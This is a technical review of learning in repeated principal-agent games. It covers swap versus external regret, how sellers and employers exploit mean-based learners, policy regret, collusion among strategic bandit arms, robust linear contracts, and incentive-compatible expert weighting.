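An agent needs at least three actions to have low external regret and high swap regret. If he has only two, his gain from swapping them in every round equals his gain from always playing the first plus his gain from always playing the second. Low external regret means that both of those gains are small, so their sum is small too.

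Deng and colleagues give a three-action game that separates the two kinds of regret. The version below has a number filled in and lists the principal's payoff first.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal plays Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Principal plays Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the principal commits to Down more than half the time, the agent plays Middle and she gets −2. If she plays Down half the time or less, she can't average more than 0 whatever he does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

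Suppose the agent uses a mean-based algorithm, meaning that he almost never picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. Under multiplicative weights, for instance, each action has a weight that grows by a fixed percentage for every unit of payoff, and the agent picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. The principal plays Up for the first half of a million rounds and Down for the second half.

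| Rounds | She plays | He plays | Totals for Left, Middle, Right at the end | She earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500,000 | Up | Left | 50,000; −500,000; 0 | 0 |
| Next 50,000 | Down | Left | 0; −450,000; 0 | 0 |
| Last 450,000 | Down | Right | −450,000; 0; 0 | 900,000 |

Leaving out his occasional experiments, she averages 0.9 a round. Middle is his best response to Down throughout the second half, but he avoids it until the game ends because it did poorly in the first half. His total payoff is 0. No single action would have given him more, so he has no external regret. But he would have gained 450,000 if he had played Middle in every round where he played Right, so his swap regret is 0.45 a round.

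An agent can protect himself by keeping a separate record for each action he plays. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a review by Jason Hartline, explains how this works in the game above. When the agent switches to Right, he starts a new record for the rounds in which he plays it. That record contains only rounds of Down, in which Middle would have earned him 1 more each time, so he soon moves to Middle and the principal gets −2. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour generalized this idea by running one learning algorithm for each action. The protection adds little to the regret bound. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the review's bound is about 0.002 for average external regret and about 0.004 for average swap regret.

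Deng and colleagues prove that this protection works in every game of this kind. Whenever a no-swap-regret agent has played an action over some set of rounds, that action must be nearly a best response to the principal's average behaviour in all the rounds where he played it. She therefore earned about what she would have earned by committing to that average and letting him best-respond, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same limit holds for any no-regret agent who has only two actions, or whose game with the principal is zero-sum.

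### Free goods first, high prices later

Braverman and colleagues showed how much a seller can gain from a mean-based buyer. In their example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer half the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and 1 dollar a quarter of the time, an average of 50 cents a round. The best fixed price earns the seller 25 cents a round.

Instead, she lets him bid either 0 or 1 dollar. A bid of 0 gets him nothing, and a bid of 1 dollar gets him the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs a dollar in the second half. For each valuation, he keeps a separate record and bids whatever has worked best. Over a million rounds, the records for bidding 1 dollar develop as follows.

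| His valuation | Total gain at halfway | Loss per round after that | Stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 125,000 dollars | 75 cents | After two thirds of the game |
| 50 cents | 250,000 dollars | 50 cents | At the very end |
| 1 dollar | 500,000 dollars | 0 | Never |

The seller earns about 333,000 dollars, compared with 250,000 from a fixed price. With more options for the buyer to bid on, she can take nearly everything the item is worth to him. Suppose a buyer always values the item at 50 cents, and each option is free for a while and then costs 1 dollar for the rest of the game.

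1. Option 1 is free for the first 100,000 rounds, which gives it a record of 50,000 dollars in his favour.
2. Option 1 then starts to cost 1 dollar, and option 2 becomes available free of charge. He stays with option 1 because of its record, which shrinks by 50 cents a round while option 2's grows by 50 cents. The two records meet after 50,000 rounds, and by then he has paid 50,000 dollars.
3. He moves to option 2, which is free for another 40,000 rounds. When it starts to cost 1 dollar, option 3 becomes available free of charge. Option 2 now has a record of 45,000 dollars, so he pays for 45,000 rounds before moving on.
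4. The cycle repeats, a tenth shorter each time. With enough options, his payments of 50,000, 45,000, 40,500 and so on approach a total of 500,000 dollars.

He gets the item in every round and pays about 50 cents on average, which is all it is worth to him. A buyer with a valuation of 25 cents would leave each option after half as many paid rounds and pay 25 cents on average. The seller therefore doesn't need to know the buyer's valuation, and she can use the same auction if it varies. A buyer who values the item at 1 dollar pays only 90 cents on average, because the first tenth of the game is free, but a shorter free period reduces the seller's loss. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several mean-based buyers competing for one item.

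Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop paying a dollar for something worth 50 cents. The buyer can't tell whether the high price is temporary. They concede that the auction is unnatural, since it requires him to bid more than the item is worth to him. If he never overbids, the seller can still earn more than she would from a fixed price by gradually lowering the minimum bid. In the example with three valuations, this earns her about 292,000 dollars.

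Their remedy for the buyer is an algorithm that also learns from how he behaves at lower valuations. When the item is worth 50 cents to him, he also considers bidding as he would if it were worth 25 cents. Bidding that way, he would have stopped buying after two thirds of the game. Against this algorithm, the seller can't do better than the best fixed price. Low swap regret isn't always enough to protect the buyer, because his private information changes from round to round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that in such games an agent needs a stronger property, low linear swap regret, to hold the principal to the Stackelberg value.

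### A generous contract, then no pay

An employer can use the same trick with wages. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a success is worth 1 to the principal, who can pay only for success.

| Worker's action | Cost to him | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Hard work | 1/2 | 1 |

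If the principal has to offer the same contract in every round, she can pay 1/3 for a success and get moderate effort, or pay 2/3 and get hard work. Either way, she nets 1/3 a round. Suppose instead that she pays slightly more than 2/3 for a success in the first half of a million rounds and nothing after that. A mean-based worker works hard in the first half. At the halfway point, hard work and moderate effort each have a cumulative payoff of about 83,000. Once the pay stops, hard work loses him 1/2 a round and moderate effort only 1/6, so he switches to moderate effort and continues until the end of the game, when its cumulative payoff runs out. She gets half a million rounds of moderate effort without paying for them and averages 5/12 a round, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract.

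Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that when the principal pays the agent a share of what he brings in, no other sequence of contracts earns her more from a mean-based agent. Deng and colleagues had described the general version of this problem as steering the agent's records from one region to another, but left open how to find the best route.

The worker in this example ends up with nothing, but in other cases both sides gain. Suppose three levels of effort bring in 1, 1.8 and 4.5 and cost the worker 0.05, 0.45 and 2.61. The principal's best fixed contract pays him 5% of what he brings in. He makes the lowest effort, she nets 0.95 and he nets 0. If she instead offers slightly over 80% for five eighths of the game and then nothing, he makes the highest effort at first and the middle one after the pay stops. She averages about 1.24 and he averages 0.45. She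 gains by paying temporarily for effort that would be too expensive to pay for throughout.

To time the switch, the principal has to know when the relationship will end. If the first worker stays for two million rounds and she never resumes payment, he does nothing in the second million. Her average then falls to about 0.21, below the 1/3 she could have had. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that her guaranteed advantage over a fixed contract shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens. The worker can keep his regret low without knowing the end date.

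### What a principal can count on

A principal can earn close to the Stackelberg value against a no-regret agent by holding her commitment fixed, without trying to exploit the agent. Deng and colleagues prove this for games in which none of the agent's actions is redundant.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, work out how close she can get. Let $V$ be the Stackelberg value, $R$ the agent's average external regret per round and $S$ his average swap regret. If he has no private information, she can secure at least

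$$V - c_1\sqrt{R}$$

per round, and she can't get more than

$$V + c_2 S,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the game. After a million rounds, $R$ and $S$ might both be 0.001. Ignoring the constants, she could then fall short by about 0.03 but exceed $V$ by only 0.001.

The square root comes from a trade-off. Suppose the principal makes the reply she wants better for the agent than any other by a margin $m$, which lowers her payoff by about $m$ a round. Since any other reply loses the agent at least $m$, he can choose one in at most a share $R/m$ of the rounds, and each time she can lose up to 1. Her total loss per round, $m + R/m$, is smallest when $m$ is $\sqrt R$. Lin and Chen give a case in which no strategy improves on this rate.

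The upper limit may take a very long time to have any effect, as an example in Hartline's review shows.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal plays Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.001 |
| **Principal plays Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the agent prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But he loses only 0.001 by playing Left, so the principal can still earn 0.5 a round when his average swap regret is 0.0005. If his average swap regret after $T$ rounds is $1/\sqrt T$, it takes four million rounds to fall to that level, and ten billion to limit her to 0.01 a round. The constant $c_2$ is 1,000 in this game. The agent has little reason to learn faster, because he loses so little by playing Left.

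Lin and Chen's principal can't commit to a strategy. The agent never sees her strategy in advance and learns only from what happens. This matters most when she gives advice, as in the example of the platform recommending whether to proceed with a request. Theorists usually distinguish persuasion, in which the adviser commits to a rule for making recommendations, from cheap talk, in which she doesn't. If the user simply learns how well following each recommendation has worked out, persuasion and cheap talk become the same problem. The principal also has little to gain by changing her strategy over time, because according to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), her best long-run reply to an agent with no swap regret is to repeat her Stackelberg strategy in every round.

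The guarantee is weaker when several agents are learning. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret agents in which the principal earns less than the Stackelberg value. That value assumes the agents settle into a Nash equilibrium, but learners may instead settle into patterns where their actions are correlated.

Assumptions about regret can also replace assumptions about beliefs. In the standard theory, the drug company and the regulator share a common prior, the same initial estimate of how likely the drug is to work. Camara and colleagues drop this requirement. Their principal can commit and also learns from experience, but she relies on the agent's low regret instead of knowing what he believes. Hartline's review explains why they use swap regret. If the regulator approves in some rounds and rejects in others, the pattern of his choices may reveal information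 he had at the time. Low swap regret means he made good use of any information his choices reveal.

### When both sides choose how to learn

The side that loses in these examples is the one whose adaptation the other can predict. A seller who uses bisection loses to a buyer who knows how each refusal will change the price, and a mean-based buyer loses to a seller who knows when he will stop paying. But predictability harms a learner only if its learning rule can be exploited. An agent with no swap regret may be just as predictable, but in games without private information, the principal gains almost nothing in the long run from predicting what it will do.

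In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) ask which algorithm an agent should commit to if he doesn't know the principal's payoffs and she will play her best strategy against it. They find games in which some other algorithm does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every possible principal, and much better against some. No algorithm beats a no-swap-regret algorithm in this way. But infinitely many other algorithms are also unbeaten, and an agent who has a good idea of what the principal wants may do better with one of them, like the worker who gained from being exploitable.

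*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies a repeated game in which each party picks an algorithm that is a best response to the other's. One party knows both sides' payoffs, and the other has only partial information about them. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed party earns her Stackelberg value. But if neither party randomises over algorithms, in some cases the less informed party can't earn his in any equilibrium. Either he never learns enough about the game, or he could learn enough, but using that knowledge would make the other party switch to an algorithm that kept him ignorant.

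A principal trying to learn an agent's type is usually the less informed party. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues argue that in earlier work, such a party reached the Stackelberg value only because at least one side wasn't playing its best response. If neither party knows the payoffs at the start, the less informed one can still do better than the other, provided that the game's structure lets it learn the payoffs faster.

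## Adversarial agents and worst-case guarantees

When a principal does not want to assume that the agent learns, plans or has any particular goal, theorists call the agent adversarial. They use the word in four different ways, and the principal's guarantee depends on which meaning applies.

| Meaning | What the agent may do | What the principal can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed payoffs | Whatever hurts her most, because her losses are his gains | Her minimax value, without learning anything |
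| Behaviour fixed in advance | Anything, as long as he doesn't respond to her | Sublinear regret against her best fixed action |
| Arbitrary order | Best-respond, but agents of different types come in any order | Sublinear regret, under either of two extra assumptions |
| Reactive behaviour | Anything, including responses to her past actions | Sublinear regret that may mean very little |

### Opposed payoffs and behaviour fixed in advance

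Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. She loses 3 if an attack on A succeeds and 1 if an attack on B succeeds, and the attacker gains whatever she loses. If she guards A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, her average loss is $3(1-p)$ when he attacks A and $p$ when he attacks B. These are equal at $p = 0.75$, so she loses 0.75 a round on average whichever target he attacks. With any other $p$, he could make her average loss higher.

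Her maximin payoff is therefore −0.75. In a zero-sum game, this is also the lowest payoff the agent can force on her, called the minimax value. If he plays well, she can't improve on it by learning. But if he always attacks B out of habit, she can guard B and lose nothing.

She can exploit such habits with an algorithm designed for behaviour fixed in advance. One-time customers who know nothing about her earlier offers fit this assumption because they can't respond to those offers. With $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, standard no-regret algorithms such as EXP3 keep regret to about $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, ignoring constants, or 1,200 for two actions and a million rounds.

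The defender also gets her minimax value this way. If she guards A 75% of the time, she loses 0.75 a round on average against any sequence of attacks. So at least one of the two fixed choices, always guarding A or always guarding B, would have given her an average loss of no more than 0.75, and the algorithm does nearly as well as the better of the two.

### Greedy agents in an arbitrary order

*Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who pays agents to choose among $N$ options. The agents belong to $K$ types and arrive in any order. Workers on a crowdsourcing site, for instance, may arrive in waves after someone mentions a task on a forum. The principal sees which option each agent takes but not his type. Only the order of arrival is adversarial, since each agent is still greedy.

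If she doesn't know how the types respond to payments, her regret can be linear, as in this example with a number filled in.

| Option | Her reward | Type 1's reward | Type 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.905 |
| C | 0 | 0.905 | 0 |

If the principal pays nothing, type 1, which makes up 40% of arrivals, picks C, and type 2 picks B. Paying exactly 0.705 for A makes both types indifferent between A and their original choice, and in this example type 1 then moves to A while type 2 stays with B. The principal averages 0.4 × 0.295 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.418. If she pays slightly less, nobody moves and she averages 0.3, and if she pays slightly more, both types move to A and she averages less than 0.295. She knows only that the right payment is between 0.70 and 0.71, and bisection brings her closer without ever reaching it. Over a million rounds, she loses about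 118,000 compared with paying exactly 0.705.

The problem arises here even with random arrivals, but it depends on both types switching at exactly the same payment. If type 2 needed a cent more than type 1, any payment between their two thresholds would work, and the principal could find one. But a worst-case guarantee must also cover cases where that range is far narrower than a cent.

Liu and colleagues give two assumptions that make sublinear regret possible. Under one of them, the principal knows how each type responds to every payment, though not who will arrive next. She then needs to consider only the smallest payment that moves each type to each option. With ten options and five types, that leaves 50 candidates. Treating them as 50 unrelated options in a bandit problem would give a regret of about 7,100 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. But the average value of every candidate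 depends only on how often the five types arrive, so she can use what she learns from one payment to judge the others. Her regret is then of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{KT\log N},\; K\sqrt{T}\},$$

or about 3,400 here. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better.

Alternatively, she needs no knowledge of the types if a small change in payment changes the agents' choice probabilities only slightly, which is plausible if each agent's tastes vary a little at random. Let $L$ be the maximum rate at which the probabilities change with payment. She tests payments on a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$. The best grid point may earn her about $L\varepsilon$ less per round than the best payment, and testing all $N/\varepsilon$ points adds about $\sqrt{NT/\varepsilon}$ to her regret. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to balance these two losses gives a regret of order $(LN)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or 31,000 for ten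 options and $L = 3$. This order is again the best possible up to logarithms. She has to know $L$ to choose the grid.

Both bounds apply when the principal can offer a payment on only one option at a time. If she can offer payments on all ten at once, the bound for smooth responses grows like $T^{11/12}$, because she has far more combinations to test.

A forward-looking agent who came back every day could pose as any type he liked. The bounds would then compare the principal's earnings with what the best fixed payment would have earned her from the types he pretended to be, which may be very little.

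### Regret and policy regret

Ordinary regret, the principal's version of external regret, evaluates every alternative action against the replies the agent actually made. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this makes sense only if he would have replied the same way to those alternatives. Otherwise, the benchmark describes a strange situation in which he reacts to her real actions while she secretly plays something else.

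An algorithm can even achieve low regret by provoking the agent, in which case it has merely learned, in the words of Arora and colleagues, "how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose one of the principal's actions makes the agent so angry that nothing she does in the next round earns her anything. If she repeats that action forever, she earns nothing, but her regret is close to zero because no alternative would have earned anything against the same replies.

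Ordinary regret can also be high when a player does well. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 a round. Their ordinary regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds, because each would have earned more by defecting if the other had kept cooperating regardless. Two players who keep their ordinary regret low end up defecting and earn 0.2 a round.

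Policy regret replaces the agent's actual replies with the ones he would have made. Write $y_t^x$ for his action in round $t$ if she had played $x$ from the start. Her policy regret is

$$\max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x,y_t^x) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t,y_t).$$

If he doesn't react to her, this is the same as ordinary regret.

No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every agent. Suppose a shopkeeper can offer to pay a supplier weekly or monthly, and one of these terms offends him, but she doesn't know which. If she offers that term in the first round, he never delivers anything. Otherwise he delivers goods worth 1 in every later round, whatever she does. Any algorithm offers one of the terms first with probability at least one half, and that term may be the one that offends him. If it is, she loses at least about 500,000 on average over a million rounds, compared with always offering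 the other term. Her ordinary regret is still zero, because once he has stopped delivering, neither term gets her any goods.

She can do better if the agent eventually forgets. Suppose his behaviour depends only on her current action and the last $m$. Arora and colleagues let her take any ordinary algorithm and play each action it picks for $\tau$ rounds in a row, then tell the algorithm the average result. Only the first $m$ rounds of each batch reflect older actions. If the original algorithm has regret $R(T)$, her policy regret is at most

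$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Over a million rounds in batches of 100, an algorithm with regret $\sqrt T$ loses about 10,000 through learning and another 10,000 for each round of the agent's memory. In general, policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, and the principal doesn't need to know the agent's memory length $m$. The batches here give the agent time to forget, while Haghtalab and colleagues used them to make manipulation unprofitable.

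Later work keeps some version of this restriction. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares the principal with the best fixed policy, given the response the agent would settle into after seeing that policy $m$ times in a row.

But an agent with a short memory can still stay hostile indefinitely. Suppose he remembers only the previous day and is hostile whenever either side was hostile that day. If the principal is hostile once, he is hostile the next day, and remembering his own hostility keeps him hostile from then on. Excluding such cases requires restricting his memory of his own actions as well as his memory of hers.

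Policy regret also treats the agent's way of reacting as fixed, so it still doesn't count what a seller loses to a buyer who refuses high prices whatever policy the seller uses.

### Contractors who share the market

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, show what can happen when a principal uses a worst-case algorithm with self-interested agents. In each round, the principal hires one of several contractors. His work produces a value that only he sees, and he decides how much of it to pass on to her and keeps the rest.

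Suppose contractor A's work is worth 1 a round and contractor B's is worth 0.8. If they compete, A passes slightly more than 0.8 on to the principal, gets nearly all the work and keeps about 0.2 a round. If neither passes anything on, the principal gets nothing, and an algorithm such as EXP3 will probably hire them equally often. A then averages 0.5 a round and B averages 0.4, so both prefer this to competing.

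If each contractor can see what the other passes on, they can enforce the arrangement with a threat. Each passes on nothing until the other passes on something, and from then on he passes on everything he earns. A principal with low regret moves quickly to whoever passes on more, so a contractor who breaks the arrangement soon loses the work or has to pass on nearly as much as his rival. In the simplest case, with two equally good contractors, the one who breaks the arrangement gains at most the principal's regret bound plus 1 over the whole game.

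The contractors can also collude if they see only who gets hired. Each works out how likely the principal is to hire him next and passes on a small amount if his chances are poor. This steers the algorithm towards whoever has had less work. If a contractor falls too far behind, he starts passing on everything. For two contractors and an algorithm with regret $\delta$, the principal earns at most about $\sqrt{T\delta}$. With a million rounds and $\delta$ around 3,700, this bound is 61,000, ignoring constants, compared with the 800,000 she would earn if the contractors competed.

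Her ordinary regret stays low because each contractor passes on almost nothing whenever she might hire him. Policy regret doesn't reveal the problem either, because if she had always hired A, he would have had no reason to pass on anything.

An equal split sustains collusion only if the best contractor earns more by sharing than by competing. With ten contractors, he gets a tenth of the work. If his work is worth 1 and the runner-up's is worth 0.8, he averages 0.1 a round by sharing but keeps 0.2 by competing. For two contractors, Braverman and colleagues show that an unequal split can sustain collusion whatever the difference in value. They leave open whether this holds for larger groups.

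In *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms*, Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2024) extend the scheme to agents who share information only with their neighbours in a network. They simulated ten agents, three with average values of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 and seven with an average value of 0.4. Over 500,000 rounds, the agents got roughly equal amounts of work and the principal earned 105,169, or 0.21 a round, about a quarter of the second-best agent's average value. Her average earnings were still well above zero because they shrink only slowly under collusion as the game gets longer. The simulated agents followed the scheme by design, so the result doesn't show that agents would discover it themselves.

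### Making the contractors compete

Braverman and colleagues repair the problem with a version of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

1. The principal hires each contractor once and treats what he passes on as his report of his average value.
2. She picks the contractor with the highest report and tells him the second-highest. He has to pass on that amount in every round from then on. If he fails once, she drops him for good. If he never fails, he gets one extra round in which he keeps everything.
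3. At the end, she gives the contractors some rounds in which they can keep everything. A contractor who reported $w$ gets a number of these rounds that rises with $\log w$.

The last step makes honesty pay. A contractor with an average value of $\mu$ gives up $w$ in the first round and gains $\mu\log w$ from the extra rounds at the end. The difference,

$$\mu\log w - w,$$

is largest when $w = \mu$. Honesty is his best strategy whatever the others do, so the principal earns nearly 0.8 a round in the example. She can't guarantee more than the second-highest value with any mechanism that gives each agent such a dominant strategy. The intuition is that A could always behave like a contractor whose work is worth barely more than B's.

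The contractors could still collude if one can bribe another. B would give up less than 3 over the whole game by reporting 0.01 instead of 0.8. A would then have to pass on only 0.01 a round, saving him about 790,000 over a million rounds. The mechanism also learns only at the start, so it fails if the contractors' values later change.

The mechanism allows an agent to pass on more than he earned in a round. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) rules this out. For example, an online shop can hide a sale from an advertiser but can't invent one. In this setting, the earlier approach has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, measured against the second-highest value. The paper's algorithm drops agents one by one as they fall behind. An agent who withholds more gets dropped sooner, so the principal can get him to report honestly with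 a smaller bonus. Her regret falls to order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, close to the rate for ordinary bandits.

### Choosing among forward-looking agents

The contractors decide how much value to hand over, whereas the agents in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) decide how hard to work under a contract that already fixes their share. For example, a college endowment repeatedly chooses one of several fund managers or puts its money in an index fund at no cost. It might pay the manager 10% of what he earns above the index. The market may behave in any way, and the managers' beliefs about it may be wrong.

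The endowment wants to do as well as if it had given the best manager a guaranteed job for all $T$ rounds. Low ordinary regret doesn't guarantee this, because a manager who has to compete for the job may behave differently from one who is guaranteed it. Collina and colleagues therefore also require the selection algorithm to be monotone, meaning that a better return in one round never lowers a manager's chance of being hired later.

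A manager with a guaranteed job works as hard as is worthwhile for today's pay. A competing manager never works less than that, because working harder would earn him more today and, by monotonicity, leave him at least as likely to get later work. The bound on ordinary regret means that the endowment does nearly as well as if it had always hired the best manager at the returns the managers actually produced. Those returns are at least as good as they would have been with a guaranteed job, so the bound also applies to policy regret.

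For $k$ managers and returns between −1 and 1, the bound is

$$2\sqrt{k}\,(\log k)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

With four managers and one decision a month for 50 years, the bound allows an average loss of 0.88 per decision, which is close to no guarantee. It falls to 0.1 only after about 3.5 million decisions.

The result also assumes that each manager responds to events in the market but not to what the other managers have done. Collina and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists. But there may be other equilibria, and managers who watched one another could collude as the contractors did.

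A manager who gets 10% of his performance relative to the index would owe money after a bad year, and few managers would accept that. The endowment can instead keep a running tab for each manager, pay any positive balance at the end, and forgive any debt. A manager deep in debt might then stop trying, since good returns would only reduce a debt he will never have to pay. To prevent this, the selection algorithm must also have low swap regret. This means that the endowment would not have done much better by using the index fund in every round it gave to a particular manager, so his total performance relative to the index, and therefore his tab, can't be far below zero. However, the endowment may owe its managers a lot by the end, and they have to trust it to pay.

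### Contracts that are robust to unknown options

Sylvain Chassang used a similar debt scheme in 2013 for a single long-lived agent. Such contracts require few assumptions about the environment, but they still depend on the agent acting in its own interest.

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, applies the same idea to a single contract. The principal knows some of the agent's options, but he may have others she has never thought of. She judges each contract by its worst result over all the options he might have. The best contract is linear, meaning it pays him a fixed share of what he produces.

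Suppose she knows only that he can produce 100 at a cost to himself of 4. If she pays him a share $\alpha$, he can be sure of $100\alpha - 4$. He will choose an unknown option only if it gives him at least that much, and since his costs can't be negative, he must then produce at least $100 - 4/\alpha$. She keeps at least

$$(1-\alpha)\left(100-\frac{4}{\alpha}\right).$$

| His share | The least he will produce | The least she will keep |
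|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 |
| 50% | 92 | 46 |

If the principal knew that the agent had no other options, she would pay him 4% and keep 96. By paying 20%, she guarantees herself 64 even if he has options she doesn't know about. A bonus of 20 for producing at least 50 would pay him the same for the option she knows. But he might have an effortless way to produce exactly 50, which would leave her with only 30.

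In *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, Kambhampati (2022) shows that the principal can raise her guarantee further by choosing at random among several linear contracts. This requires her to believe that randomising protects her against the uncertainty. Randomising would not help if the worst possible options could depend on which contract she draws.

A truly hostile agent would produce nothing at any share, so the principal's guarantee would be zero. Her guarantee of 64 depends entirely on the assumption that the agent prefers more money to less. Offering the same contract in every round would also remove any reason for him to mislead her, but she might then keep only 64 each round when she could have learned to keep more.

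### When to prepare for the worst

The strongest reason to assume an adversarial agent is that the principal needs to know very little about him. A seller who relies on a buyer's impatience can have linear regret if she underestimates his discount factor, but a worst-case bound doesn't depend on the discount factor. If most of a principal's agents come only once, ordinary regret also measures how much better she would have done with the best fixed policy. Corruption budgets extend the guarantee to a limited amount of deliberate interference.

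Guarantees are much harder to obtain against agents who return and react. An ordinary regret bound may compare the principal with a benchmark close to zero, as it did with the colluding contractors. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret without restrictions on how the agent reacts. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) even says that external regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. Low external regret still guarantees the principal her minimax value, but for a seller that value is zero.

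Caution can also make things worse. Braverman and colleagues prove that every algorithm with low worst-case regret allows collusion in some cases. They don't prove that agents will collude, and it is an open question whether some low-regret algorithm also has an equilibrium in which the principal earns a good income. The agents' motives also matter. The restaurants in Feng and colleagues' model wanted as many customers as possible and did only limited harm, whereas the contractors wanted to keep money, which gave them a reason to share the work.

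Relying on self-interest is also risky, because an agent may not be self-interested. In the auction for contractors, a saboteur could report the highest value at a cost of at most 1, win the contract and then pass on nothing. The principal would drop him, but the mechanism doesn't hold a second auction, so she would lose nearly all her income. EXP3 would shift to the contractors who were still paying.

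## Delegated forecasts, classifications and decisions

A principal often wants an agent's judgement rather than his labour. She may ask him for a forecast, sort applicants by what they show her, or leave a decision to him. In many of these cases she can't pay him for good results, so he has other incentives, such as how much influence she gives him.

### Forecasters who want influence

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, use the example of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls and gave more weight to pollsters with better records. It also published its ratings of pollsters, so they had a commercial reason to want a high one.

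Whether this makes an expert honest depends on how the principal measures his errors. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the absolute loss is the distance between his forecast and the outcome, and the quadratic loss is the square of that distance.

| His forecast | Average quadratic loss | Average absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
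| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under quadratic loss he does best by saying 70%. In general, if he believes $b$ and reports $p$, he expects a loss of

$$(p-b)^2 + b(1-b),$$

which is smallest at $p=b$. A scoring rule with this property, that an honest report gives the best expected score, is called proper. Absolute loss isn't proper. It rewards him for rounding every forecast to 0 or 100%.

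In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' model, the principal multiplies each expert's weight after every round by a number that depends on his forecast and the outcome. An expert who wants to maximize his expected weight in the next round reports honestly if and only if that number is a proper score. The standard algorithm meets this condition with quadratic loss but not with absolute loss, under which an expert who believes an event has a 49% chance reports 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, the principal has to break a tie between opposite forecasts, although the experts' true beliefs together clearly favour the event.

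The principal could keep absolute loss as her own measure of success and update the experts' weights by a proper scoring rule, but the two then rank experts differently. Any symmetric strictly proper rule favours an expert who always says 50% over one who is completely right half the time and completely wrong the other half, though their absolute losses are the same. Roughgarden and Schrijvers use this gap to build sequences of events that lead the principal to trust the wrong expert. They prove that under mild conditions no algorithm has vanishing regret for absolute loss when experts are selfish, though such algorithms exist for honest experts. The best algorithm they found for selfish experts has a long-run loss of up to 2.62 times that of the best expert.

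In this model, an expert who looked many rounds ahead would also report honestly if he thought the events were independent. His expected final weight would then be a product with one factor per round, and honest reporting maximizes each factor.

### Relative influence

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that reputation is relative, since nobody gains influence if every expert's weight doubles. They assume that each expert cares about his share of the total weight, and show that experts can then manipulate the standard algorithm even with quadratic loss.

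Suppose 100 experts say an event is impossible and one thinks it has a 50% chance. The principal multiplies each expert's weight by 1 minus half the expert's loss. If the event happens, the other 100 lose half their weight, so whatever weight the dissenter keeps is about twice as large a share of the total as it would be if the event didn't happen. A low loss is therefore worth more to him if the event happens, and he maximizes his expected share by reporting about 66%.

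Their remedy, Weighted-Score Update, compares each expert with the weighted average of all of them. If $\pi_i$ is expert $i$'s current share and $\ell_i$ his loss, his next share is

$$\pi_i\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_i-\textstyle\sum_j \pi_j\ell_j\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how strongly one round affects the weights. The shares always add up to 1, so there is no total for him to exploit. His own loss enters only through the term $-\eta\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\ell_i$, and he can't change the multiplier by what he reports. He therefore wants the smallest expected loss, which under a proper rule means telling the truth. For $K$ experts, the principal's regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$, or about 3,000 for ten experts and a million rounds. That is the same order as the best possible with honest experts and a general loss function.

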